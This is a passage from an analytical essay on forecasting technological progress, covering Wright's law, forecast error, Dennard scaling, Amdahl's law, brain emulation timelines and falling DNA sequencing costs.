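where y is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative production, and B and w are constants. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, and ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

If progress depends on time, a buyer can simply wait for a technology to improve, but under Wright's law progress depends on production, so waiting helps only if somebody keeps building the technology. To apply Wright's law to brain mapping, a forecaster would first have to predict how much brain tissue laboratories were going to map.

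Past data rarely show which rule is right. The economist Devendra Sahal explained why in 1979. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt) while cost falls as e^(−mt), each doubling of production takes the same time, and cost falls by the same share during each doubling. Wright's law then holds automatically, with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies they studied, and the values of w they measured were close to m/g.

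Researchers disagree about whether Wright's law or a trend in time is more reliable when production stops growing exponentially. Nagy and colleagues suspect that Wright's law would do better over long periods. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in an earlier working-paper version of the 28-domain study, reached the opposite conclusion. When they used patents as the measure of effort, they got good fits for fewer than half of the domains, while the trend in time fitted all of them. They concluded that time works better for long histories that span many designs, and that Wright's law may suit a single design made in one factory. But patents are only a rough substitute for production, so this is not a clean test of Wright's law.

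### How forecasts go wrong

A curve that fits past data well can still forecast badly. Nagy and colleagues tested how well formulas forecast by hindcasting. They took records for 62 technologies, each spanning 10 to 39 years, and fitted a formula to the data up to an earlier date. They then used the formula to forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

They tried six formulas, including Wright's law and a simple exponential trend in time. One that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it. Wright's law forecast best, and the exponential trend was nearly as accurate. Accuracy varied much less between formulas than between technologies.

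All the formulas made larger errors the further ahead they were used to forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured error as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the real and the predicted cost. The square root of this error started at about 0.17 and rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead. At ten years it is 0.42, so the logarithmic error is 0.18 and the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The factor rises to nearly 3 at twenty years and about 7 at thirty, though few of the records were long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

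An error of a factor of seven moves the date of a milestone by about six years if the doubling time is two years, and by about twenty years if the doubling time is seven years. Some slow technologies are easier to predict, and some of the best forecasts in the study were for beer, sugar and aluminium.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained where such errors come from and tested their explanation on 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it moves by a fixed amount (the trend) plus a random shock. A 2015 version of the paper separates the forecast error into two parts. Shocks accumulate from year to year, and the forecaster has only an estimate of the trend. In the simplest case, where the shocks are independent, the variance of the error is

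K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from the shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the trend. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, and the trend term is larger for longer forecasts. With ten past yearly changes and a forecast thirty years ahead, the trend term accounts for three quarters of the variance.

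When Farmer and Lafond compared their formula with hindcasts, the errors for many technologies and forecast horizons followed nearly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate in advance how wrong a projection is likely to be. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a likely range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. A thirty-year projection of brain scanning, based on a shorter record, should have a range at least as wide.

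### Solar panels

Solar panels complicate the view that chips have improved exceptionally fast. However, *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2015, rejected the idea that solar panels and batteries follow "a Moore-esque decline in cost". It pointed out that over half a century, the computing power of a chip of a given size had grown more than a billionfold, while the output of a silicon panel of a given size had roughly doubled.

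The article attributed the difference to physics. A smaller transistor is faster and uses less power, so shrinking it improves almost everything at once. A solar panel has to cover an area to catch sunlight, so shrinking it does not help. Panels had become cheaper because factories grew, used less labour and wasted less material. The article concluded that their cost depended on production rather than time, so a timetable like the chip industry's would require forecasting production, which is difficult in a fast-growing market.

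These observations about panels are correct, but they don't rule out a steady exponential fall in cost. Watts per dollar grew by 9.5 percent a year from 1968 to 2009, and an exponential curve explains 94 percent of the variation in the logarithm of that series. The objection about production is also weak while production itself grows exponentially, as the article concedes in a footnote. Nagy and colleagues put the doubling time of solar production at roughly three years. With that doubling time and the 9.5 percent rate, Sahal's formula gives a w of about 0.4, which means that cost falls by about 25 percent with each doubling of output.

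Chinese manufacturers sold solar panels for roughly 60 cents a watt in 2015 and around 10 cents by 2024. The price halved about every three and a half years, twice as fast as before 2009. Some of this fall came from a glut, with factories selling at a loss, so the underlying decline was probably slower.

The cost of solar panels fell exponentially over a long period with hardly any improvement in the device itself, so the sceptics were wrong to think that only chips could achieve this. But even during the steep fall after 2015, panels took longer to halve in price than chips took to double their transistors, and over the forty years before 2009 they took almost four times as long. Solar power is evidence that many technologies improve exponentially, but not at a common rate.

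The article's most useful point for forecasters was that panels are only part of the cost of rooftop solar. In 2015 a complete installation cost more than four times as much as its panels, so even free panels would have cut the customer's bill by less than a quarter.

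## Why some technologies improve faster than others

From about 1970 to the mid-2000s, processor chips improved almost four times as fast as solar panels. Engineers and economists have traced such gaps to the physics of making things smaller, the number of parts that each design change affects, the time it takes to test an idea, knowledge borrowed from other fields, and spending on research. Neuroscientists could get more money and better tools, but they cannot shrink the synapses they study the way chipmakers shrink transistors.

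### The physics of shrinking

A team at IBM worked out why shrinking a transistor also made it faster and less power-hungry. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, calculated what happens when engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, κ:

- Each transistor covers 1/κ² of the area, so κ² times as many fit on a chip.
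- The current falls to 1/κ of its old value, and so does the capacitance (the charge a circuit must move for each volt). Switching time is proportional to voltage × capacitance ÷ current, so it also falls to 1/κ.
- Power is voltage × current, so each transistor uses 1/κ² as much.
- A chip with κ² times as many transistors, each using 1/κ² as much power, gives off the same heat as before.

Engineers call these rules Dennard scaling. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical κ for one generation of chips. Each generation therefore had twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, so a chip did nearly three times as much switching for the same manufacturing cost and electricity. Dennard's team tested the rules with κ = 5, shrinking the path that current takes through a transistor from 5 micrometres to 1, and the small transistors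 behaved much as predicted.

A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. How fast it rises depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't slow the rise. Dennard and colleagues pointed this out in 1974, when the leakage was still small, but by 2005 it had become a serious problem. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that engineers could no longer lower the turn-on voltage, and that operating voltages had hardly fallen since the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s. If voltage stays fixed while everything else follows Dennard's rules, heat per unit of area rises by a factor of κ², so it doubles with each generation. To limit the heat, chip makers had to stop raising clock speeds.

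The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out that without Dennard scaling, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip. This is fair for the early decades, but density kept doubling through most of the 2010s, after voltages had stopped falling. The end of Dennard scaling mainly stopped the automatic gains in speed and energy efficiency.

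Other technologies gain less from a change in size. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, compare chips with blast furnaces. Computing speed per unit of volume grows with the cube of the shrinkage, so making features 10 percent smaller raises it by 37 percent. A furnace improves as it gets larger, because its capacity depends on its volume and its cost mainly on its surface. But making it 10 percent wider raises its capacity per dollar by only about 10 percent. Combustion engines gain no more than furnaces do. This threefold difference in scaling could explain part of why chips have improved six or seven times as fast as engines. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that comparing two technologies is not a rigorous test.

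Brain mapping can't improve the way chips did, by shrinking the parts, because biology fixes the size of synapses and a complete map has to include all of them. Finer images only add to the work, because they contain more data points. But solar panels became much cheaper without shrinking, and brain mapping could too, with faster microscopes and more of them.

Of the tools used in neuroscience, electrodes for recording neurons come closest to improving the way chips do. Manufacturers can make them with the same methods as chips and fit more on a probe by making each one smaller. But a smaller electrode doesn't make neurons fire faster, and the probe still has to reach every part of the brain it records.

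### Parts that depend on one another

A change to one part of a machine often forces changes to others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple model of how this slows progress. In the model, a technology has many parts, each with its own cost, and changing any part affects d parts, including itself. At each attempt, an inventor picks a part at random and draws new costs for all d parts it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if those parts now cost less in total.

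Suppose a new version of a part can cost anything from nothing to a dollar, with every cost equally likely, and that all parts currently cost 10 cents. If the parts are independent (d = 1), one attempt in ten succeeds in lowering the cost. If each change affects two parts, the two new costs must add up to less than 20 cents, which happens once in 50 attempts. With four parts, the new costs must add up to less than 40 cents, which happens about once in 940 attempts.

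Success also becomes rarer as costs fall, because there is less room for improvement. McNerney and colleagues show that after many attempts, cost follows

cost ∝ m^(−1/(γd))

where m is the number of attempts so far and γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. In the example above, γ is 1, which gives these results:

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Total attempts needed to halve the cost | Total attempts needed to cut it tenfold |
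|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 4 | 16 times as many | 10,000 times as many |

With d = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts cost by about 20 percent, a typical figure for Wright's law. The model can also produce a Moore-type trend. If the total number of attempts doubles every two years, cost halves every 2γd years, which is every two years for independent parts and every eight years when each change affects four parts. Two fields whose attempts grow at the same rate can therefore improve exponentially at very different rates.

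In real designs, some parts have more connections than others. The model then predicts that the part hardest to improve will eventually make up most of the cost. If there is only one such part, progress stalls for long periods and then jumps when somebody improves it.

The model simplifies invention by assuming that inventors try changes at random and that the design stays fixed. Real engineers use what they know, and they can rearrange a machine so that its parts interfere less. McNerney and colleagues also say that γ is hard to measure separately, so it may be unclear whether a technology improves slowly because its parts have complicated connections or because the parts themselves are difficult to improve.

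Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tested for the predicted effect in 27 technologies. They took the 100 most-cited patents in each and counted six words that inventors often use when one part causes trouble for another: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the word count explains about a third of the variation in rates. Aircraft patents used the words most often, while patents for CT and MRI scanners were among those that used them least.

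This supports the model only modestly, because word counts are a crude measure. Patent writers in different industries may have different writing habits. Basnet and Magee also had to leave out genome sequencing, the technology in their data closest to biology, because the chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count.

The engineer Daniel Whitney gives a physical reason why chips have an advantage. A machine that carries a lot of power works efficiently only if its parts match each other electrically or mechanically, so a change to one part affects the next. A chip handles information at very low power, and its designers can waste some of that power to keep the parts from disturbing each other. Heavy machines also have to save weight, so a single part often does several jobs.

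Nobody has measured d for brain mapping, but the steps involved clearly depend on one another. A new way of staining tissue can change how well it slices, how visible cell borders are under the microscope and how many mistakes the tracing software makes. A laboratory can reduce this dependence by redesigning its equipment. Modellers have less freedom, because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's existing connections. If changing one type of neuron in a model affects the activity of many others, modellers cannot simplify the design to make it easier to improve.

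### How long a test takes

McNerney and colleagues model progress as a function of the number of attempts rather than years, so progress per year also depends on how quickly people can try something and see whether it worked. A programmer whose test takes ten minutes could run more than 50,000 tests a year, one after another. A mouse takes about ten weeks to grow from conception to breeding age, so an experiment that depends on breeding gets through about five generations a year.

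Making a chip is slow too. A silicon wafer spends around three months in an advanced factory, about as long as a generation of mice. But chip engineers learn a lot from each run. Dennard and colleagues put transistors with channels from 0.5 to 10 micrometres long on one test chip, so a single run tested a range of sizes. They also knew the physics of silicon well enough to predict with computer models how a design would behave before they made it. No model of a mouse brain is good enough to replace experiments on mice.

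Neuroscientists can partly make up for slow tests by running many at once. In McNerney and colleagues' model, this makes up for the slowness completely, because no attempt depends on the result of an earlier one. In practice, researchers usually need the result of one experiment to choose the next, so they learn less from testing a thousand mice in one week than from running a thousand experiments in sequence.

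Slow tests alone do not explain a low rate of improvement. If two fields each make a constant number of attempts per year, one with tests that take minutes and the other with tests that take months, both double their total attempts between year 10 and year 20. If they also have the same γ and d, cost falls by about the same percentage in both over that period. The field with quick tests is far ahead, but neither improves exponentially, because that requires the number of attempts per year to keep growing.

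Chip designers achieved this partly because faster computers let them simulate more designs, which is the feedback Kurzweil describes. The same feedback works for the parts of brain science done on computers, such as software for tracing neurons. It works much less well for experiments on living animals. Laboratories can add animals and record more neurons in each, but the animals still need the same time to grow, learn and recover from surgery.

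### Ideas from other fields

A field that improves slowly can still benefit from inventions made elsewhere. Basnet and Magee's example is total internal reflection, the effect that keeps light inside a glass fibre. Engineers use it to send data, take fingerprints and build fluorescence microscopes.

In Basnet and Magee's model of technical progress, inventors combine existing ideas in pairs. Every successful combination joins a common pool that all fields can use, so the pool grows exponentially. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, it grows by about 12 percent per step. Growth can stall when there are too few basic ideas to combine. In simulations that began with only five basic ideas and rarely added a new one from science, the pool repeatedly ran out of combinations, and average growth fell to about 4 percent per step. This suggests that a field may need scientific discoveries as well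 as engineering, although Basnet and Magee chose the numbers for convenience rather than estimating them from data.

A field's own rate of improvement in this model is

K_J = A × K / d

where K is the growth rate of the common pool, A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in size (about 3 for chips and 1 for furnaces) and d is McNerney and colleagues' measure of interactions. Borrowed ideas raise K for everyone. The differences between fields come from A and d.

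Patent data partly support this. Basnet and Magee cite an earlier study of 28 technologies by Benson and Magee, which found that all of them drew heavily on knowledge from outside their own fields. Neither the amount they borrowed nor the number of patents in the field predicted how fast they improved. Benson and Magee compared outside knowledge to a rising sea that lifts all technologies equally. A better predictor was how often other inventors cited a field's patents within three years of publication, which correlated with the improvement rate at 0.76.

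These findings support the weak form of the tool claim. If every field depends on ideas from elsewhere, brain science surely benefits from advances in computing, optics and materials. But the findings give no reason to expect brain science to improve as fast as the fields it borrows from. Battery researchers also had ever cheaper computers from 1970 to 2004, but batteries improved by only 7 percent a year. MRI and CT scanners improved much faster over roughly the same period, perhaps because turning measurements into an image is a computing task.

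### Money and researchers

The exponential growth in Basnet and Magee's model requires inventive effort to keep increasing. At every step, inventors try to combine each idea in the pool with another, so they make more attempts as the pool grows. If they could make only a fixed number of attempts per step, growth would no longer be exponential.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined how much effort Moore's law had required. They use a simple equation:

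growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimated the number of researchers from the research spending of dozens of semiconductor companies. According to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a critical essay on the paper in Asterisk, transistor density grew by a steady 35 percent a year, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The paper treats the growth rate as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, so productivity must have fallen to one eighteenth, a decline of about 7 percent a year. Taken literally, this equation implies that with only as many researchers as in 1971, density in 2014 would have grown by about 2 percent a year, a rate more typical of corn yields.

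Moore's law therefore depended on growing spending on research. Chip makers could afford this because each generation of chips brought in more revenue, and they used a shared timetable to judge how much progress they had to fund. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that this growth in effort was unsustainable, and that its limits must be part of the reason computing power now grows more slowly.

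Some economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth in output rather than observing them directly. In an example from Asterisk, seed companies develop better varieties every year but farmers are slow to buy them, so crop yields stagnate even though research is going well. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, using 45 years of patents from American firms. They found that patents per unit of research had risen, but that the same growth in patents came with less growth in the firms. According to Asterisk, breakthrough patents per research dollar had also tripled since 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

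This objection is strong against Bloom and colleagues' conclusions about the whole economy but weaker against their figure for chips, because transistor density is a physical measurement and companies that invented denser chips were quick to sell them. More patents per dollar may also reflect a greater willingness to file them.

*Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find*, a post on the Progress Forum, accepts the finding but not the pessimism. It argues that people also get better at finding ideas, and that over the long term this has generally outweighed the growing difficulty. The chip industry is one piece of evidence against this, since its research effort rose eighteenfold over four decades even though its tools improved. That rise is weaker evidence about what happens when tools improve much faster than they did before 2014.

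The patent studies from MIT seem to contradict Bloom and colleagues more directly. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* notes that Moore-type trends continue even in fields where the number of patents does not grow exponentially, and suggests that the trends do not depend on effort. But patents measure effort imperfectly. Even if differences in effort do not explain why some fields improve faster than others, each field may still need growing effort to keep up its pace.

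If chips needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up their pace, a field that improves slowly may be short of money and people rather than inherently slow. Few people work on brain emulation compared with the chip industry, so multiplying their number would cost relatively little, but the results might still be disappointing. Bloom and colleagues found that research on the main American crops grew between sixfold and 24-fold from 1969 to 2009, depending on the crop, while yields rose by only about 1.5 percent a year. Farmers still had to wait for each crop to grow, and plant breeders had nothing like Dennard scaling, where one improvement brings several gains at once.

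## How one slow step limits a whole project

Faster computers speed up only the computing in a plant breeder's work, because the crops still take just as long to grow. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the overall speedup of a project when only some of its steps get faster.

### Amdahl's law

If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

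speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose computing takes 60 percent of a project's time and becomes 1,000 times faster. Computing then takes 0.06 percent of the project's original time, while the other steps still take 40 percent. The whole project takes 40.06 percent of its original time, so it is about 2.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast computers could not raise the speedup above 2.5, because the limit is 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the original time spent on computing.

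| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few doublings of computing speed. If computing initially takes 60 percent of a project's time, the first doubling makes the whole project 43 percent faster, and the tenth adds about 0.15 percent.

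Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued against the idea that computers could advance only by linking many processors together (Amdahl, 1967). About 40 percent of executed instructions were "housekeeping", such as organising data, which seemed to have to run one after another. Special-purpose machines might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit the gain from extra processors to a factor of five to seven.

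Two decades later, a team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics problems more than 1,000 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work was sequential, so the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's formula was only 110 to 200 times. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explained that people with a bigger computer usually take on a bigger problem. The sequential part stays about the same size while the rest grows, so the sequential share of the work shrinks.

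Gustafson's argument works only if the slow part does not grow with the project. In brain mapping it does grow, since ten times as much tissue needs ten times as much cutting and imaging. The argument fits modelling better, because a modeller can use extra computing power to simulate the same brain in more detail. But a more detailed simulation has more unknown values that somebody has to measure.

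Amdahl's formula also assumes that the steps follow one another. In real projects they overlap, which shortens the project but reduces the gain from faster computers. If the computing and the laboratory work in the example ran side by side, the project would take as long as the computing alone, or 60 percent of the sequential time. Making the computing 1,000 times faster would cut that to 40 percent, the time the laboratory work takes, so the project would finish only 1.5 times as fast.

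Speeding up one step can even delay the result. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) considers chip design, where AI agents can produce more candidate designs than engineers and testing software can check. The number of accepted changes then falls, even though there are more candidates.

### When the fast input becomes cheap

The same arithmetic applies to money. If a project spends $60 million of its $100 million budget on computing, and computing becomes 1,000 times cheaper, the total cost falls to $40.06 million. The other work then makes up 99.9 percent of the cost, so nearly any further saving has to come from there.

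In 1967, the economist William Baumol described the equivalent for whole economies, known as the cost disease. Industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slower productivity growth, including many services, make up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

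How tightly the slow input limits the result depends on how easily the fast one can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to measurement, a σ of 0.5 means that researchers will use about 5 percent more computing for each unit of measurement. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula for output made from many tasks. With only two inputs, computing C and measurement M, it becomes

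Y = (0.6 × C^r + 0.4 × M^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 match the earlier example. If C rises 1,000-fold and M stays the same, output grows by these factors:

| σ | Growth in output | Limit with unlimited computing | Computing's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Falls |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Falls |
| 0.8 | 15 | 39 | Falls |
| 1 | 63 | None | Stays the same |
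| 2 | 375 | None | Rises |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is identical to Amdahl's law. The bottleneck argument depends on σ being less than 1. In that case measurement is what economists call a weak link, and no amount of computing can make up for a shortage of it. If σ is greater than 1, cheap computing can raise output without limit.

σ is probably below 1 for the American economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, citing the share of private business income that went to computers. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept growing enormously. With σ below 1, the share should fall as computing power grows. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive,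 because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

Slow steps can be automated, however. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their later productivity growth if they had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The figure is rough, since they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when. But it suggests that most of the benefit of fast-improving machines comes from giving them more of the work. In Amdahl's terms, raising p matters more than raising s. Once computing is 1,000 times faster, another thousandfold gain adds almost nothing to the overall speed of the project in the example, but raising computing's share of the original work from 60 to 90 percent would lift the speed-up from 2.5 to 9.9.

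In brain research, computation could replace some measurements. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but reveal little of its chemistry. If software could infer a synapse's strength from its shape, researchers would not have to measure the strength separately. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) list this among the main uncertainties about emulation and say that scanning would be far simpler if it worked. It can work only if the images contain the information. Where two synapses look identical but behave differently, σ for that measurement is close to zero.

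Economists and AI optimists disagree about how long such limits will last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of their dispute over growth to weak links, the steps that hold back a whole process. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up some sciences more than others, depending on how far each field can remove the bottlenecks in testing ideas.

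### Dates for projects that need several things

A project that needs three things can't be finished until the last one is ready. Suppose computing, scanning and modelling each have an even chance of being ready by 2050. If the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. For the project to have an even chance of finishing by 2050, each would need about a 79 percent chance of being ready by then.

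If a project needs three components, and the date for each follows a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years, the median date for the last one is 2062. A forecaster who expected the whole project to be finished in 2050 would be about twelve years too early, even if every component forecast were correct.

The effect is weaker when the components' arrival times are correlated. If whatever speeds up one component speeds up the others just as much, all three arrive together and the chance stays at 50 percent. If the arrival times follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the chance is 25 percent.

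Progress in different areas of brain research is likely to be somewhat correlated. For example, better microscopes make image-processing software more useful, and better models create demand for faster computers. Sandberg and Bostrom note that slow progress in one area can also reduce demand and funding for others. They saw no single technology that had to come first, so work could advance in every area at once. That makes the project easier to start, but completing an emulation still requires all the technologies.

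### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It divides brain emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and simulating the model, and discusses what drives progress in each.

Computing, the part of the project that Moore's law applies to, has the strongest support because the mass market pays for it whether or not anyone wants to emulate brains. Microscopy, image processing and computational neuroscience depend on research grants and niche applications, so their funding is smaller and less reliable. A few capabilities are needed almost only for emulation, such as handling large amounts of tissue, scanning at high volume and identifying cell types and synapses automatically. Few people worked on these, and Sandberg and Bostrom considered them the hardest to forecast.

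A rich sponsor could fairly easily buy more microscopes or computers, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra funding to do less to advance understanding of the brain.

They had trends good enough to extrapolate to dates only for computing. They used two trends to estimate when $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time at various levels of detail. The processing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years in the trend based on supercomputers, and every 6.4 years in the trend based on ordinary computers.

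| Level of detail | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire and connect | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| The above plus the chemicals of metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Most workshop participants thought the right level was in the first three rows, where the dates run from 2019 to 2087. In the second row, two reasonable readings of the same industry's progress give dates 35 years apart.

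The first row can already be checked against Kurzweil's recent figure of half a trillion calculations per second for a dollar. At that price, $1 million buys 5 × 10^17 calculations per second, half the requirement. The supercomputer trend was too optimistic, but the requirement should be met long before 2042 if Kurzweil's calculations are comparable to the roadmap's.

The roadmap's chapter on computing concludes that human brain emulations "should be possible before mid-century" if the second level is detailed enough. That date follows from the processing estimates, but emulation would also require the scan and the model to be ready.

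### Sandberg's timing model

Six years later, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put all the components into one forecast. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result and repeats this many times, here 100,000, to show how the results spread. These are the quantities it draws:

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Level of detail needed | Centred near electrical activity within neurons, with a spread of about one level |
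| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Growth of computing | S-curves fitted to random resamples of past data, so growth eventually levels off |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | Some time in the next 30 years |
| Time from start to a successful scan | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time from start to a working interpretation of scans | Much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

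In each run, emulation arrives when the last of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience is ready. Scanning and neuroscience share a start date, so they tend to be early or late together, while hardware varies independently of both.

The median arrival date for emulation was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and the chance of arrival before 2040 was only 2.4 percent. These figures exclude the fifth of runs in which computers levelled off before they were powerful enough for emulation. The model also assumes that the problem of interpreting scans can be solved.

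Hardware came last in 56 percent of the runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. The apparent support this gives the computing-is-enough claim depends heavily on the assumption that scanning a human brain takes about a decade once serious work begins. Sandberg based that estimate on the Human Genome Project. If every start year is equally likely, half the runs have a working human brain scanner by about 2040, so scanning is rarely the last step. Sandberg calls the inputs "the author's own guesses" and recommends treating the predictions with great skepticism.

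The neuroscience estimate is the weakest. Sandberg doubts that anyone can tell which solved problems are similar enough for a forecaster to use as a comparison until the work is well advanced. If neuroscience is the last part to be completed, emulation could arrive suddenly after decades of apparent stagnation, with computers already powerful enough to run many copies. If hardware is last, emulations of smaller animals would give plenty of warning.

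Even the computing forecast is sensitive to the choice of data and curve. With a different set of historical data, the median moved only to 2059, but hardware never became good enough in 51 percent of the runs. With a pure exponential curve instead of the S-curves, the median moved to 2115, because that curve followed the slower long-term trend and missed the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg writes that alternative data and curves do not drastically change the conclusions. That is fair for the alternative data but hard to accept for the exponential curve, which delays the median by half a century.

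The model's budget covers only computing. Sandberg acknowledges that the model places no limit on the cost of scanning, so it treats a scan as available once the technology exists, whatever the price. Adding a limit could delay the scan in some runs but never bring it forward, so the omission makes the dates too early. If the first human brain scan cost 100 times what a project could afford, the project would have to wait for the cost to halve between six and seven times. That would take about 13 years if the cost halved every two years and about 47 years if it halved every seven.

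The model also leaves out slow emulations, which makes its dates too late. It requires an emulation to run in real time, but one running at one-hundredth of that speed would need only one-hundredth of the computing power. Allowing slow emulations would make the hardware date earlier, while limiting scanning budgets would make the scanning date later. These corrections partly cancel in the arrival date, but both make computing less likely to be the limiting step.

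## What DNA sequencing and drug discovery show about biology

Kurzweil expected brain scanning to speed up as DNA sequencing had, and sequencing is the best precedent for the common-rate claim. Sequencing a genome means reading the order of its chemical letters, called bases. A human genome has about three billion bases, and the cost of reading them has fallen faster than the cost of computing. Drug companies could use cheap sequencing and computers, yet the cost of developing a new drug kept rising until about 2010.

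### The price of reading a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in May 2022, and the rate of decline changed twice in between.

| Period | Cost per genome | Fall | Halving time |
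|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 920-fold | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 15-fold | 2.7 years |

If the cost of sequencing a genome had halved every two years, as Moore's law would suggest, it would still have been about $74,000 in 2022. But extrapolating from only part of the record would have been misleading. Extending the trend up to October 2007 gives about $14,000 for May 2022, about 27 times the actual cost, while extending the trend of the next four years gives a hundredth of a cent.

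These figures cover labour, chemicals, machines and overheads. They exclude the cost of developing the technology, assembling the sequence and interpreting it. NHGRI calculates the cost of a genome from the cost per base, so the figures are not the amounts actual projects spent.

NHGRI's series stops in May 2022, and Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* still ended there in November 2026. Later numbers come from the industry. According to DataHub, Illumina, the dominant maker of sequencing machines, reached $200 per genome about a year after the series stopped. Manufacturers' prices often leave out a laboratory's staff and overheads, so part of the drop from $525 may not be real. synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* reports that a newer machine, the UG 100, can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an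 hour of human work to start a run.

### Why the price fell in a burst

Until October 2007, NHGRI's centres used Sanger sequencing, which sorts DNA fragments by length in thin tubes and reads 500 to 600 bases from each. A machine typically had about a hundred tubes and could read only one fragment per tube at a time.

The machines that replaced it attach millions of fragments to a surface. In the most common version, chemicals add one glowing base to every fragment, and a camera photographs the whole surface. The colour of each spot gives that fragment's next letter, so each round reads millions of letters at once. The fragments are short (75 to 150 bases), and software places each one by comparing it with an already assembled human genome. Short fragments are harder to place, so laboratories read every part of the genome about 30 times instead of six. The new machines were still far cheaper,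 even though they had to produce five times as much data per genome.

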